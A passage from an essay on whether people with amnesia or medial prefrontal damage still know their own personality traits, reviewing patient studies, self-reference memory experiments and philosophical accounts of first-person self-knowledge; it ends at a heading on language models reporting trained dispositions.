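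Other parts of Roger's brain may also have taken over during the roughly 30 years after his injury. His researchers accept that this is possible, but reply that such a recovery would show that the region is not necessary. Even so, healthy people could still use the region to judge their traits. Time may not be the whole explanation, because Stendardi's patients were still inconsistent as a group, though their injuries were between 14 months and more than 16 years old.

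The tests also differed. Roger completed a personality questionnaire, J.S. judged traits, and the six patients rated activities. Healthy people's retest reliability on the questionnaire was only .71, not near-perfect, so it could have revealed a serious problem in Roger. But these studies don't show whether J.S. would have given steadier answers to the same questionnaire. The study of Roger also doesn't report how consistently he rated other people.

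The cause of the damage suggests another explanation. Roger's infection destroyed his hippocampus as well as most of his medial prefrontal cortex, while J.S. and the six others had aneurysms. A patient who can still remember recent events might think of different incidents at each session, and call himself friendly after remembering a pleasant evening but unfriendly after remembering an argument. Roger could not remember recent events, so he had little to go on except an old and stable idea of himself.

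On this account, damage to the medial prefrontal cortex makes people judge their own traits from whatever examples come to mind, as the exemplar model describes. Klein's priming experiment could test this. If such patients recall examples when they judge a trait, they should then be quicker to recall an incident that matches it. Judging a trait does not have this effect in healthy people.

### Does J.S. show that self-knowledge has its own store?

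When Klein and his co-workers described K.R. in 2003, their case for a separate store still lacked a patient who had lost only the knowledge of his own traits. D.B. knew his own traits better than his daughter's, but he might have learned them more thoroughly. That explanation does not easily fit J.S., because an injury that weakened all knowledge equally should not have impaired what he knew about himself while sparing what he knew about someone else.

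J.S.'s case therefore strengthens the evidence for a separate store, but it does not clearly show that a person can lose only trait self-knowledge. Stendardi's patients were inconsistent about everyday activities too, and *The Temporal Unfolding of Event Construction while Thinking Aloud* concludes that damage to the lower medial prefrontal cortex impairs personal semantic memory more generally. By contrast, *The contribution of the left anterior ventrolateral temporal lobe* describes a patient, MK, in whom damage to that region impaired knowledge of some autobiographical facts but spared knowledge of personal traits. The reverse case would be someone who knew where he had gone to school and what jobs he had held, but could not reliably say whether he was shy.

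Even a clear case of the reverse pattern, in which a patient can judge another person's traits but not his own, would not prove that the brain stores self-knowledge separately. D.B. might have judged himself by noticing his inclinations and judged his daughter from damaged stored knowledge. J.S. might have had intact stored knowledge of the other person but an impaired ability to notice his own inclinations. Each patient would then have lost a different method of judging traits, which would explain both results without a separate store for self-knowledge.

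But if this alternative is right, J.S. should have been able to fall back on a stored description of himself, as Roger apparently did. Perhaps he had one but kept trying to judge his inclinations instead, with unreliable results. Or perhaps his injury prevented him from retrieving it, in which case the region does more than register inclinations.

### How hippocampal and prefrontal damage affect the judgment

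People with damage to the hippocampus and the surrounding medial temporal lobe, such as the seven patients in *Who Are You?*, usually give stable answers about their traits. Their main difficulty seems to be finding out that they have changed.

Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex seems more likely than hippocampal damage to disrupt the judgment itself. J.S. gave inconsistent answers about his traits, as did the six patients about what they were likely to do. A person with prefrontal damage may have no settled answer, whereas a person with hippocampal damage may be confidently and consistently wrong because he is describing his old self.

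The evidence from prefrontal damage is weaker. Only J.S. showed the problem with personality traits, and Roger gave stable answers with very little of his medial prefrontal cortex left. The region probably helps people judge themselves consistently, but Roger's case suggests that not everyone needs it to do so.

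## The memory advantage for self-related words in amnesic patients

J.S. and the other patients with medial prefrontal damage gave inconsistent answers when researchers asked what they were like. Researchers can also look for self-knowledge indirectly, by testing how well people remember trait words they have judged. People usually remember a word like "stubborn" better after considering whether it describes them than after considering whether it describes someone else, which psychologists call the self-reference effect.

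T. B. Rogers, N. A. Kuiper and W. S. Kirker discovered the memory advantage for self-related words in 1977. Endel Tulving, who later tested K.C., had already shown with Fergus Craik that people remember a word better after thinking about its meaning than after attending to a more superficial feature. According to *An online paradigm for exploring the self-reference effect*, Rogers and his co-workers added a question about the self to this kind of experiment. For each trait word, participants answered a question about its appearance, sound or meaning, or about whether it described them. They were best at remembering the words they had applied to themselves.

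More than 100 studies have since found a similar advantage. *Social Collaboration Does Not Shape the Effects Caused by Self‐Encoding* describes what is now the standard version of the experiment. Participants judge whether some words describe themselves and whether other words describe another person, then try to pick out the words they have seen from a list that includes new ones.

### Two explanations of the advantage

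Rogers and his co-workers thought that people compare each word with a self-schema, an organised set of beliefs about what they are like, and that this comparison leaves a "rich" memory of the word. In the strongest version of this explanation, the self is a special structure in memory, with no equivalent for what people know about others.

Alternatively, people may remember these words better simply because they know so much about themselves. A woman who asks herself whether she is stubborn can connect the word to her job, her marriage and her temper, which helps her remember it. Kelley and colleagues credit this view partly to earlier work by Stanley Klein, and in 2002 considered the dispute unresolved. According to *Neural correlates of the self-reference effect*, the psychologist F. S. Bellezza instead emphasised organisation, arguing that the self provides an ordered set of cues that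 a person can go through again when trying to recall the words.

If ordinary elaboration explains the advantage, a person should remember words about anyone she knows very well almost as easily as words about herself. The choice of the other person therefore matters, because an advantage over words about a television presenter may show only that people know themselves better than they know the presenter.

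Both explanations require people to have some knowledge of themselves and use it when they judge the words. So if an amnesic patient remembers more of the words he judged in relation to himself, he probably has an idea of himself that he can still use.

The memory advantage does not require an accurate idea of oneself. A man who wrongly believes he is brave can connect the word "brave" to that belief as easily as a man who is right about it. K.R. might have shown a normal advantage by comparing each word with her personality as it was before her illness.

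The absence of an advantage is even harder to interpret. A patient may know his traits but fail to connect the words to them, or make the connection and forget it within minutes. And if he recognises hardly any words, a difference between self-related and other words would be hard to detect.

### Patients whom self-reference helped

Matthew Grilli and Elizabeth Glisky, psychologists at the University of Arizona, tested whether people with poor memory could use their self-knowledge to learn new material. They focused on self-imagining, which is imagining an event from one's own point of view. They found that it improved recognition in people with neurological damage, and then moved on to harder tests of recall.

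*The Self-Imagination Effect* (Grilli and Glisky, 2011) reports a study in which 16 memory-impaired patients learned word pairs by forming a visual image, thinking about the meanings, imagining another person in an event, or imagining themselves in one. Imagining themselves led to the best recall when the researchers later supplied a cue, and still did after half an hour. The benefit did not depend on how well the patient's memory worked. Because imagining another person led to worse recall, imagination alone can't explain the result.

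Grilli and Glisky's later experiment, *Imagining a Better Memory* (2013), is closer to the question of trait knowledge. Fifteen patients with brain injuries and 15 healthy people learned five lists of 24 trait adjectives, using a different method for each list, and then recalled as many words as they could without cues. Memory Key's *Self-imagination helps memory in both healthy and memory-impaired* gives the patients' average scores for four of the methods.

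| What patients did with each trait word | Words recalled, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Thought of a rhyme | 3.2 |
| Remembered a time when they had shown the trait | 5.7 |
| Thought about how the trait described them | 7.3 |
| Imagined themselves acting out the trait | 9.3 |

The fifth method, thinking of a definition, helped more than rhyming but less than any of the methods involving the self. The healthy people recalled about as many words after thinking about how a trait described them as after remembering an occasion. Only the patients did better when they didn't have to remember anything specific, as we would expect from the summary model.

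The patients' scores aren't directly comparable with those of the healthy people, because the patients learned each list in four sets of six words, while the healthy people learned all 24 together. None of the five methods involved another person's traits, so the patients might have done just as well by thinking about how each word described a brother or a friend.

The success of self-imagining also has some bearing on whether patients could judge their traits by introspective computation. These patients could imagine themselves acting out a trait well enough to help their memory. But the experiment doesn't show that they could use their imagination to find out what they were like, because a gentle man can imagine shouting at a waiter without feeling any inclination to do it.

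Self-imagining may help people with Alzheimer's disease only briefly. In one experiment, patients who imagined themselves in a scene related to a word, such as dancing for "waltz", recalled more words after 20 seconds but not after 20 minutes. Healthy controls showed the same pattern, so the disease may not explain why the benefit was so brief.

### Prefrontal patients who lost the advantage

The memory advantage for self-related words is most clearly lost in patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex. Carissa Philippi and her co-workers tested six such patients in *Medial PFC Damage Abolishes the Self-reference Effect* and found no advantage. In *Present and future self in memory* (2021), Stendardi, Biscotto and colleagues repeated the finding in seven men whose damage followed a burst aneurysm, comparing them with eight people who had brain damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people.

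Participants judged 90 trait words, 18 in each of five conditions. In one condition, they decided whether each word described them now, and in another, whether it would describe them in ten years. In two more, they answered the same questions about Gerry Scotti, an Italian television presenter. In the fifth, they decided whether the trait was a good one. About 15 minutes later, they took a surprise test in which they had to pick out these 90 words from a list that also included 90 new ones.

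The researchers scored recognition as the share of old words a participant correctly recognised minus the share of new words he wrongly claimed to have seen. Someone who said yes to 60% of the old words and 20% of the new ones would score 0.40. Someone who only guessed would score about 0.

| Condition | Medial prefrontal damage | Damage elsewhere | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self, now | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
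| Presenter, now | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Self, in ten years | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Presenter, in ten years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Good or bad trait | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Averaged over the present and future self, the memory advantage for self-related words was 0.20 in healthy people, 0.14 in people with brain damage elsewhere and 0.00 in the prefrontal patients. The prefrontal patients' generally poor memory does not easily explain this, because the other brain-damaged group remembered words about the presenter equally poorly and still showed an advantage. The prefrontal patients had lost the advantage for both selves, although the researchers had expected them to keep it for the future self because the medial prefrontal cortex of healthy people responds less to the future self than to the present one.

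The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because healthy people recognised words almost as well after deciding whether a trait was good as after deciding whether it described them. Most of the advantage of judging themselves was therefore over judging a television presenter, which seems to have been a poor way to learn the words. This differs from the finding by Rogers and his co-workers that people remembered words better after judging themselves than after thinking about the words' meaning. However, although deciding whether a trait was good didn't involve anyone in particular, people may well have thought of themselves when doing so.

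After the memory test, participants rated from 1 to 4 how certain they were that they had or lacked each trait they had judged themselves on. The prefrontal patients averaged 2.64, compared with 3.05 for healthy people and 3.25 for patients with damage elsewhere. In all three groups, people were more likely to recognise a word if they were certain about the trait. Stendardi and her colleagues suggest that the prefrontal patients had a weakened self-schema, or had trouble bringing it to mind, and so had less to connect the words to.

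In support of this, the groups' memory advantages no longer differed significantly after the researchers adjusted for ratings of certainty and importance. But with only seven prefrontal patients, such an adjustment can make a real difference undetectable. The order of the tasks may also have affected the certainty ratings, because having just recognised "stubborn" could have made a person feel more certain about it.

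The ratings of importance may be more revealing, because the two comparison groups recognised a word more often if the trait mattered to them, but the prefrontal patients did not. This fits D'Argembeau's proposal that the region registers how much something matters to a person. If the proposal is right, these patients could have known whether they were stubborn without that knowledge helping them remember the word "stubborn".

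Damage to the lateral (outer) prefrontal cortex doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Motivated semantic control* reports an experiment with ten people who had semantic aphasia, which makes it difficult to control how one uses knowledge of words and objects. They recognised pictures that the researchers had assigned to them better than pictures assigned to someone else. According to *Control the source*, people with this condition have damage to the lateral but not the medial prefrontal cortex. The experiment also shows that the advantage may require very little self-knowledge, since a person can know that a picture is his without knowing whether he is stubborn.

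### S.G., who called himself "a new me"

S.G., an Italian painter, had a heart attack in 2010, at age 43, and his heart stopped. Afterwards he could not recall any event from his life, including his first date with his wife and the births of his daughters. He had also forgotten where he lived and his occupation. Stendardi and colleagues describe him as having focal retrograde amnesia, meaning he had lost memories of his past but could still learn fairly normally.

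He soon relearned that he was married with two daughters, and he knew a great deal about basketball, a lifelong passion. But he talked about its rules as though the sport had nothing to do with him. When researchers later asked for events from different periods of his life, he gave only two: the stillbirth of his brother when he was a child and a car accident the previous year.

At age 50, S.G. took the same test as the prefrontal patients. The researchers also tested A.T. and M.R., two men who had had strokes but remembered their pasts normally. Each patient had a comparison group of ten healthy men of similar age.

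| Condition | S.G. | S.G.'s controls | A.T. | M.R. | A.T. and M.R.'s controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self, now | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.46 |
| Presenter, now | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.19 | 0.29 |
| Self, in ten years | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.44 |
| Presenter, in ten years | 0.04 | 0.27 | −0.01 | −0.13 | 0.24 |
| Good or bad trait | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.42 |

Stendardi and colleagues conclude that S.G. had lost the self-reference effect, while A.T. and M.R. had kept it. They attribute the loss to his retrograde amnesia, arguing that personal memories supply the self-schema with information.

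But S.G. scored close to zero in every condition, so he seems to have been more or less guessing. With scores that low, he couldn't have recognised much more of one kind of word than another. His poor performance only 15 minutes after judging the words is also surprising, since his new learning was supposedly normal. His recall of a short story was just within the normal range.

The researchers included A.T. and M.R. to deal with this problem, but M.R.'s results don't help much. His advantage for the present was the difference between −0.02 for words about himself and −0.19 for words about the presenter, so he didn't recognise the words about himself either.

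Each condition had 18 words, so one word changes a score by 1/18, or about 0.06. The new words did not belong to any condition, so wrong answers to them cancel out when one score is subtracted from another. S.G. therefore recognised one word fewer about himself than about the presenter for the present, and three fewer for the future. M.R. recognised three more for the present and one more for the future. S.G., who had supposedly lost the effect, and M.R., who had supposedly kept it, thus differed by only four words for the present and four for the future.

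A.T. is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. He also scored about zero for words he had judged as good or bad, but he scored 0.32 for words about his future self. So a patient with very poor recognition can sometimes show a clear advantage for self-related words, which S.G. did not. Even so, S.G. differed significantly from his controls for the present self only on a one-tailed test.

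### Why S.G. was unsure of his traits

S.G.'s certainty ratings don't depend on his remembering any words. His average certainty about his present traits was 2.50, compared with 3.12 for his controls. This seems to count against the claim that people can forget their past and still know what they are like.

But M.R. was almost equally uncertain, at 2.56, and he had not lost his memory of the past. The researchers suggest that his uncertainty came from damage to his insula, a region they link to introspection. If so, a brain injury can make someone unsure of his traits without affecting his memory of the past, and S.G.'s uncertainty might also have come from the injury itself rather than from memory loss.

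S.G.'s scans leave this possibility open. The most reliable analysis found shrinkage in the fusiform gyrus, thalamus and cerebellum. A more lenient analysis, which is more prone to false positives, also found it in the hippocampus and several other regions. These included the posterior cingulate cortex, which is active when healthy people judge their own traits and when they recall events from their lives. Stendardi and her co-workers think that damage there and in the hippocampus probably caused both his amnesia and his lack of a self-reference effect. If so, damage to the same region could have caused both his memory loss and his uncertainty, without one causing the other.

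His uncertainty was also confined to the present. He averaged 2.89 for his traits in ten years' time, close to his controls' 2.94. It is odd that he was surer of his future traits than of his present ones, especially if he is supposed to infer the future ones from the present ones. But he judged different words in the two conditions, so the difference may only reflect a harder set of words for the present.

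We also don't know whether S.G. was wrong about himself. His average ratings of his own traits were normal, but an average doesn't show which traits he accepted. He didn't rate the same words twice, and his wife didn't rate him, so we can't make the two comparisons that the studies of K.C. and D.B. relied on. D.B. did about as well as healthy people on both, and S.G. might have too, even if he felt less sure of each answer.

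If S.G. really did know himself less well than K.C. did, the loss of events is unlikely to be the reason, because K.C. had lost those too. A more relevant difference is that K.C. kept most of the personal facts he had learned before his accident, as Davidson and colleagues report, while S.G. had to relearn even his occupation. S.G. may have lost his old summary of his personality along with these facts and built a new one afterwards. He would then have had about seven years of evidence about himself, compared with 50 for a healthy man of his age. The summary model could therefore explain why he would reasonably be less certain.

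D.B.'s case is harder to explain this way because he had also lost many personal facts, though S.G.'s initial loss may have been more complete.

Stendardi and her colleagues also cite experiments in which remembering events affected how people saw themselves. In one, participants who had just written about an important event in their lives produced more "I am" statements in a minute than participants who had written about something else. In another, young adults rated themselves as more empathetic after being reminded of times they had shown empathy. The effect was smaller in older adults and in patients with temporal lobe damage.

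These results challenge the view that memories of events never influence trait judgments, but they are less of a problem for the view that people can judge their traits without such memories. A reminder of a kind act may temporarily raise a woman's opinion of herself, even if she normally judges her kindness without recalling any particular act.

If D.B.'s self-ratings were accurate, his case alone shows that not everyone needs to recall events to judge their traits. S.G. had lost his memories and was also unsure of his traits, but his case alone can't show that one loss caused the other. To show that, researchers would need other patients who had lost their past but had no damage to regions involved in judging oneself. They would also need an easier memory test, perhaps with short lists like those Grilli and Glisky used, so that patients could recognise enough words for an advantage to appear.

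## Whether knowledge of one's traits without memories is first-person knowledge

A patient with amnesia might know his own personality in the same detached way that S.G. knew the rules of basketball. He would know a set of correct facts about a man who happens to be himself. His ratings would still be stable and match his family's, so a trait questionnaire could not distinguish this knowledge from first-person knowledge.

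An argument that K.C. had only this detached kind of knowledge could start from Tulving's conclusion about him:

1. K.C. knew his traits in the same way that he knew other facts about the world.
2. Other people could know those facts in the same way.
3. So K.C. had only third-person knowledge of his traits, like the knowledge his mother had of them.

Whether this is right depends on what "first-person knowledge" means. It could mean that K.C. thought of the traits as his own, that he could not be mistaken about whose traits they were, that he found out about them in a way nobody else could, or that the knowledge felt like his. Any of these could be true without the others, and the argument supports some of them better than others.

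### Knowing a fact and reliving an event

*A Theory of Autobiographical Memory* (Klein, German and colleagues, 2004) explains the first premise using Tulving's distinction between two kinds of awareness. Someone who recalls arriving late for an appointment has a sense of reliving it, which Tulving called autonoetic awareness, while someone who retrieves a fact only knows it, which he called noetic awareness. On this account, a man knows that he is friendly in the same way he knows that apples are edible.

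This is probably true of K.C., who could not relive anything. But it describes only how it feels to retrieve the knowledge, not where the knowledge came from. A man may know that he dislikes coriander in the same matter-of-fact way that he knows Paris is the capital of France, although he learned the first by tasting coriander and the second from a teacher. K.C. could likewise have judged his traits from inclinations that only he could notice, as the introspective computation account suggests, and still have experienced the answers as plain facts.

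The first premise also proves too much if it is only about not reliving past events. Klein's priming experiments suggest that healthy people do not usually recall events when they judge their own traits. If K.C.'s knowledge of his traits was third-person for that reason, then nearly everyone's is too.

### A report on the patient in bed 12

The second premise is that other people could know the same facts in the same way. K.C.'s mother could know that her son was reserved. But K.C. could think about this fact in a way that no one else could, and a thought experiment helps show how.

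A man with severe amnesia could find an accurate personality report about himself in a hospital ward and memorise it without knowing that it describes him. The report might describe the patient in bed 12 as stubborn, honest and uncomfortable in company, and the man might not know that he is in bed 12.

Suppose an amnesic patient reads an accurate report that the patient in bed 12 is stubborn, without realizing that he is that patient. In a sense, he now has accurate knowledge of his own personality. If a nurse asks whether the patient in bed 12 is stubborn, he says yes. But if she asks whether he himself is stubborn, the report doesn't help him until he notices the number above his bed and realizes that the report is about him.

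The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda invented a similar case, about a war hero with amnesia who studies the hero's exploits without realising that they are his own. John Perry retells it in *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023), naming the soldier Elwood Fritchey. Perry is better known for his own example, which the encyclopedia entry *John Perry (philosopher)* quotes. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess, and eventually realised that he was that shopper.

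Perry believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but didn't realize that he was that shopper. He stopped and dealt with the sack only when he thought "I am making a mess". The thought "Perry is making a mess" would have made him stop only if he also knew that he was Perry, and the same problem arises with any description. Perry therefore called "I" an essential indexical, meaning a word whose reference depends on who uses it and which no name or description can replace in explaining what a person does.

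When the man in the ward sees the number of his bed, he learns nothing new about his traits, but he can now apply the report to himself. If a nurse offers a private room to anyone who dislikes company, he has a reason to ask for one. He can reason, "The patient in bed 12 dislikes company, and I am the patient in bed 12." The second premise contains "I", so he could not have reached it by reading a longer report.

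The patients' knowledge of their traits was first-person in the sense that they could express it using "I". When researchers asked K.C. whether a word described him, he answered about himself. His mother could also know that K.C. was reserved, but not by thinking "I am reserved", so the argument that his knowledge was no different from hers fails for this sense of "first-person".

Thinking of a trait in the first person is a modest achievement, however. If K.C. had learned from his mother that he was quiet, he would still have thought "I am quiet". K.R. also thought about herself in the first person, although her self-description seems to have been years out of date.

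### Being wrong about whose trait it is

In 1968 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described some judgments about oneself as "immune to error through misidentification". If a man feels a pain in his tooth and thinks "I have toothache", he can't be right that someone has toothache but wrong about who it is. But if he sees a bleeding arm in a tangle of people after a crash and thinks "my arm is bleeding", his judgment isn't immune to this error, because the arm may be someone else's.

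This is a separate matter from Perry's. The man uses "I" or "my" in both thoughts and is ready to act on both, but only the thought about the arm depends on his having identified the right person. An immune judgment can still be wrong, because immunity rules out only the mistake of misidentifying the person.

Whether a trait judgment is immune to misidentification depends on how the person reached it. The man in the ward could have misread the number above his bed, so the stubborn patient might be someone else. If K.C. had overheard his parents saying "he's so quiet these days", he might have been wrong to assume they meant him rather than his brother. But if he imagined a friend inviting him on a trip and noticed that he didn't want to go, he could not have wondered whose reluctance it was. He might still have been wrong to conclude that he was unadventurous, since he might only have been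 tired.

Stored summaries are harder to classify. If K.C. revised his view of himself each time he behaved quietly, he never had to work out who was being quiet, so the summary would seem to be immune as well. But semantic memory does not record where knowledge came from. If his summary included remarks he had heard about himself, neither he nor the researchers could have separated them out. The same is true of anyone without amnesia who grew up hearing their family's opinions of them. So people cannot generally count on their trait judgments being immune, with or without amnesia.

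Remembering events would not necessarily make judgments about one's own traits safer. Roache's *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* retells the neurologist Oliver Sacks's story of vividly remembering a bomb falling near his family's house during the Second World War. His brother Michael told him that they had both been away at the time, and that another brother, David, had seen the bomb and described it in a letter. A person who judged her bravery by recalling brave acts could make the same mistake and credit herself with something her sister did.

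One could reply that Sacks did not really remember the bomb, because people can remember only their own experiences. Shoemaker therefore introduced the term "quasi-memory" for a state like memory, except that the experience may have been someone else's. A person has a quasi-memory if she seems to remember an experience, someone had that experience, and it caused her apparent memory in the right way. Roache explains that a quasi-memory of doing something would entitle her to conclude only that somebody did it.

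### Three views of how people know their own traits

The remaining question is whether K.C. could learn about his traits in a way that others couldn't. It makes sense to ask first whether healthy people can learn about their own traits in such a way, because if they can't, amnesia didn't take that ability from K.C.

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out what they are like in much the same way as they find out what others are like, mainly by noticing what they do and say. He thought they often know themselves better, but only because they have more evidence. Quassim Cassam defends a related view in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). People usually infer their own character, he argues, but he counts their thoughts and feelings as evidence as well as their behaviour.

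If Ryle is right, K.C. knew his own traits in the same way his mother knew them, and everyone knows their own traits in the way other people do. The argument's conclusion would then be true but would not show a deficit in K.C. He had lost the memories that were evidence of his traits, but on the summary model healthy people don't usually consult such memories either. The loss matters mainly because he could not review his past behaviour to check whether he had judged himself fairly.

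J.S.'s case is hard to explain on Ryle's view. He must have had far more evidence about himself than about the other person he rated, yet he judged the other person more accurately. A defender of Ryle could say that J.S.'s injury kept him from using the evidence about himself, but would then have to explain why he could still use the evidence about the other person.

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), emphasises a kind of self-knowledge that does not depend on observing oneself. If someone asks a woman whether she believes it will rain, she normally thinks about the weather, not about herself. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through her own mind to the world to answer the question. She comes to know what she believes by making up her mind about the rain, which her husband can't do for her even if he can predict her belief.

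Moran's view is mainly about attitudes such as beliefs and intentions, and it applies to only some traits. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can treat whether he will gamble tonight as a decision, or he can conclude from his record that he probably will. Both his decision and his record seem relevant to whether he is a reformed man. When D.B. said that he always tried to be considerate, he may have been expressing a commitment like the gambler's as well as describing himself.

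A patient doesn't need any memories to make such a commitment, and nobody can make it for him. If his values stay the same, he will make the same commitment a week later, so his ratings would be stable even though he had forgotten the first one. But W.J. accepted "boring" and D.B. accepted "sad", and presumably neither had resolved to be so. A patient also cannot learn from a commitment that he fails to do what he intends.

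The third view is that people judge their traits by imagining situations and noticing how they react, as in introspective computation. This gives K.C. a source of evidence that his mother lacked. She could imagine the friend's invitation too, but she would notice her own reaction, and she could predict her son's only if she already knew how he differed from her. If K.C. judged himself this way, the first premise is false, because he did not know his traits in the way he knew other facts.

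Even then, only part of his method was private. To get from "I don't want to go" to "I am unadventurous", he had to know what other people usually want and which behaviour counts as unadventurous, and his mother could do that part as well as he could.

The three views are compatible if people use different methods for different traits. K.C. might have noticed that he was quiet, decided that he was honest, and relied on an old conclusion that he was stubborn. His ratings don't show which method he used for each trait.

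### R.B., whose memories did not feel like his own

People who remember their past usually feel that it belongs to them. One might object that K.C. lacked this feeling, and that perhaps it is what makes self-knowledge first-person. The patient R.B. is relevant to this objection because he remembered his past without feeling that it was his.

Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe R.B. as a 43-year-old electronic design engineer with a master's degree in physics. In 2002 a car hit him while he was cycling. He suffered a head injury, a collapsed lung and several fractures, and afterwards had trouble concentrating and mild difficulty with language. His memory loss covered only the few days around the accident.

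About two months after leaving hospital, R.B. told Klein that he could remember his earlier life but did not "own" the memories. He could picture himself as a child with his family on a beach in New London, but it was like looking at "a photo of someone else's vacation". He could relive studying with friends in a lounge at MIT, but it felt like something his parents had described from their own college days. He could recall such scenes whenever he wanted, and other people confirmed the events they were able to check.

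He accepted "intellectually" that these things had happened to him, partly because the memories fitted together and led up to the present. He owned everything he remembered from after the accident. He regained ownership of the older memories one at a time and in no obvious order, so he might own one memory but not another connected with it. After about eight months he owned them all.

Because of his detachment, he wasn't upset that his injuries had left him unable to walk. He felt as if he were learning for the first time. He knew he had once been able to walk, but said "it wasn't 'me' who once could walk".

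When Klein asked R.B. whether his traits felt like his own, R.B. replied, "Yes, I definitely have no identity problem." He seems to have felt that his personality was his even while his memories felt like someone else's. This counts against the idea that trait knowledge feels like one's own only because the memories behind it do. But Klein asked him several questions at once, and Klein and Nichols report no trait ratings from R.B. or from people who knew him.

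R.B.'s other remarks suggest that facts about his present felt like his own, while facts about his past mostly did not. He said that he still owned "things that were in the present", such as his name. He also owned the fact that he had a degree from MIT, though not his memories of being there. But when he listed facts about where he had lived and who his friends had been, he said that none of it was "me". His traits may therefore have felt like his because they were about what he was like now. K.C.'s knowledge of his present traits could have felt like his own for the same reason.

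### How far to trust R.B.'s description

Klein and Nichols suggest that remembering an event normally involves two components. One supplies the scene, and the other adds the concept of oneself that people express with "I". They think R.B. had lost the second component for memories from before the accident. They explain what this concept does with an example from Perry. A man called Hector learns that a bear is about to attack Hector, but he won't run unless he also thinks "I am Hector".

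The example doesn't fit R.B. very well. Hector doesn't know that he is the one in danger, but R.B. knew that he was the child on the beach, and he used "I" freely when he described his memories. He lacked a feeling, not the thought that Perry considered essential. In a later interview he said he could infer that his memories were about him because he knew what they were about. It makes more sense to say he had to work out something other people take for granted. His judgment "I was on that beach" may therefore have lost its immunity to misidentification, since he could in principle have inferred the wrong person.

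Roache's more basic objection is that R.B.'s words do not show that only ownership was missing. R.B. said that recalling the lounge had "the feeling of imagining", so the scene may not have felt like a memory at all. His statement about the beach, that "the scene was not my memory", could mean either that it was somebody else's memory or that it wasn't a memory. Roache compares R.B.'s experience with cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes something he remembers for a new idea, as George Harrison apparently did when he reused the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord".

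She also points out that people may report that something is missing from an experience because something has been added to it. Some people with schizophrenia say that their actions aren't their own, but the leading explanation is that they experience something healthy people don't. R.B.'s memories might similarly have had an unfamiliar quality that made them seem foreign.

In his reply, *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states* (2016), Klein quotes further from over 20 pages of transcripts. R.B. compared his old memories to a film about himself that he hadn't made, and said that his newer ones felt like "things that happened to me". Klein argues that if the old memories had been imaginings, an unprecedented number of imaginings would have had to become memories within months. He adds that other conditions also disturb ownership, such as depersonalisation, in which people sometimes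 report that their memories feel alien.

Klein's argument about recovery leaves part of Roache's objection unanswered. Roache accepts that R.B. was remembering real events and claims only that the memories felt like imaginings. The memories could have stopped feeling like imaginings one at a time, just as they could have regained a feeling of ownership one at a time.

The evidence also calls for caution because it consists of one patient's descriptions of his own experience. Klein selected the passages from R.B. and, after talking to him, clarified some of them with words in brackets. Klein concedes some "expositional slippage" in the original paper and accepts that people find it hard to put such experiences into words. But R.B. introduced the language of ownership himself, and he was no longer taking pain medication when Klein tested his memory.

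The dispute matters less here than it does for theories of memory, because on both interpretations R.B. recalled real events from his life without feeling that they had happened to him. A person can therefore remember events without a sense of ownership, at least for a while and after 43 years of normal memory. Even if K.C. had recovered his memories, his past might still not have felt like his own.

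### What a person knows about himself and the subject who knows it

In *Sameness and the self*, Klein distinguishes more broadly between two things that people call the self. One is what a person can know about himself, including his traits, memories and body. The other is the subject who has the experience of knowing it. Psychologists can study the first, but Klein thinks the subject cannot be an object of study, even for itself. When a person tries to observe himself as a subject, whatever he observes has become an object.

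Klein and Gangi draw on Bertrand Russell's distinction between knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from direct contact with a thing, and knowledge by description. They argue that people are acquainted with themselves and easily use the word "self", but struggle to describe what it refers to.

Klein holds that traits belong to the part of the self that people know as an object. A healthy woman who wonders whether she is stubborn also considers herself as an object, as she might consider a friend. If knowing his traits in this way makes K.C.'s knowledge third-person, then hers is third-person too. His knowledge was still first-person in the sense that he was the subject who had it, and amnesia does not seem to remove the subject. Klein and colleagues say that D.B., for instance, had no obvious difficulty reflecting on himself or recognising his thoughts and actions as his own.

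Klein's distinction helps avoid confusing the loss of information about oneself with the loss of the subject who has that information. But it cannot explain much about the patients. If nobody can observe the subject, no test could show that it is intact in one patient and damaged in another. R.B.'s reports describe how his memories felt to him, so they are evidence about his experience, not about a subject behind it.

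Klein's work contains two views on whether knowing one's traits can give a person a sense of continuing through time. D.B. knew his traits but was apparently unaware that he had a past, and Klein and Nichols conclude that trait knowledge is not enough for a sense of being the same person over time. In a footnote, however, they suggest that trait knowledge may be the "bedrock" of people's feeling that they continue to exist. They mention a man studied in the 1930s whose awareness reportedly lasted about a second at a time, but who still felt that he was a continuing person. Perhaps someone can feel that he continues without being able to place himself at any earlier time, but nobody tested whether this man's feeling came from knowing his traits.

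### Do people with amnesia have selves?

Oliver Sacks wrote in The New York Review of Books about a patient of his who had lost most of his memory. He quoted the film director Luis Buñuel's claim that "Life without memory is no life at all" and asked what sort of self could survive in such a man. A common answer is that very little could, because a self is something like a life story and such a man can no longer tell his.

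The philosopher Carl Craver argues against this answer in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012). He thinks researchers and philosophers have been too quick to conclude that people such as K.C. lack selves because they cannot relive their pasts. The word "self" covers many abilities and characteristics, so the conclusion follows only if reliving the past is necessary for all of them.

K.C. still had preferences and close relationships, and he could apparently say what he was like. Defining a self as a person who can relive his past would exclude K.C., but it would not show that he lacked a point of view, a character or things he cared about.

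Craver's conclusion does not require K.C. to have known his traits in a special way. Even if he had learned everything about his new personality from his mother, it would still have been his, and he would have been the one acting on it. The conclusion is also consistent with K.C. having lost something important. A man who cannot recall hurting a friend may accept that he did it and apologise, but he has to take the friend's word for what happened.

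## Language models that report dispositions they were trained to have

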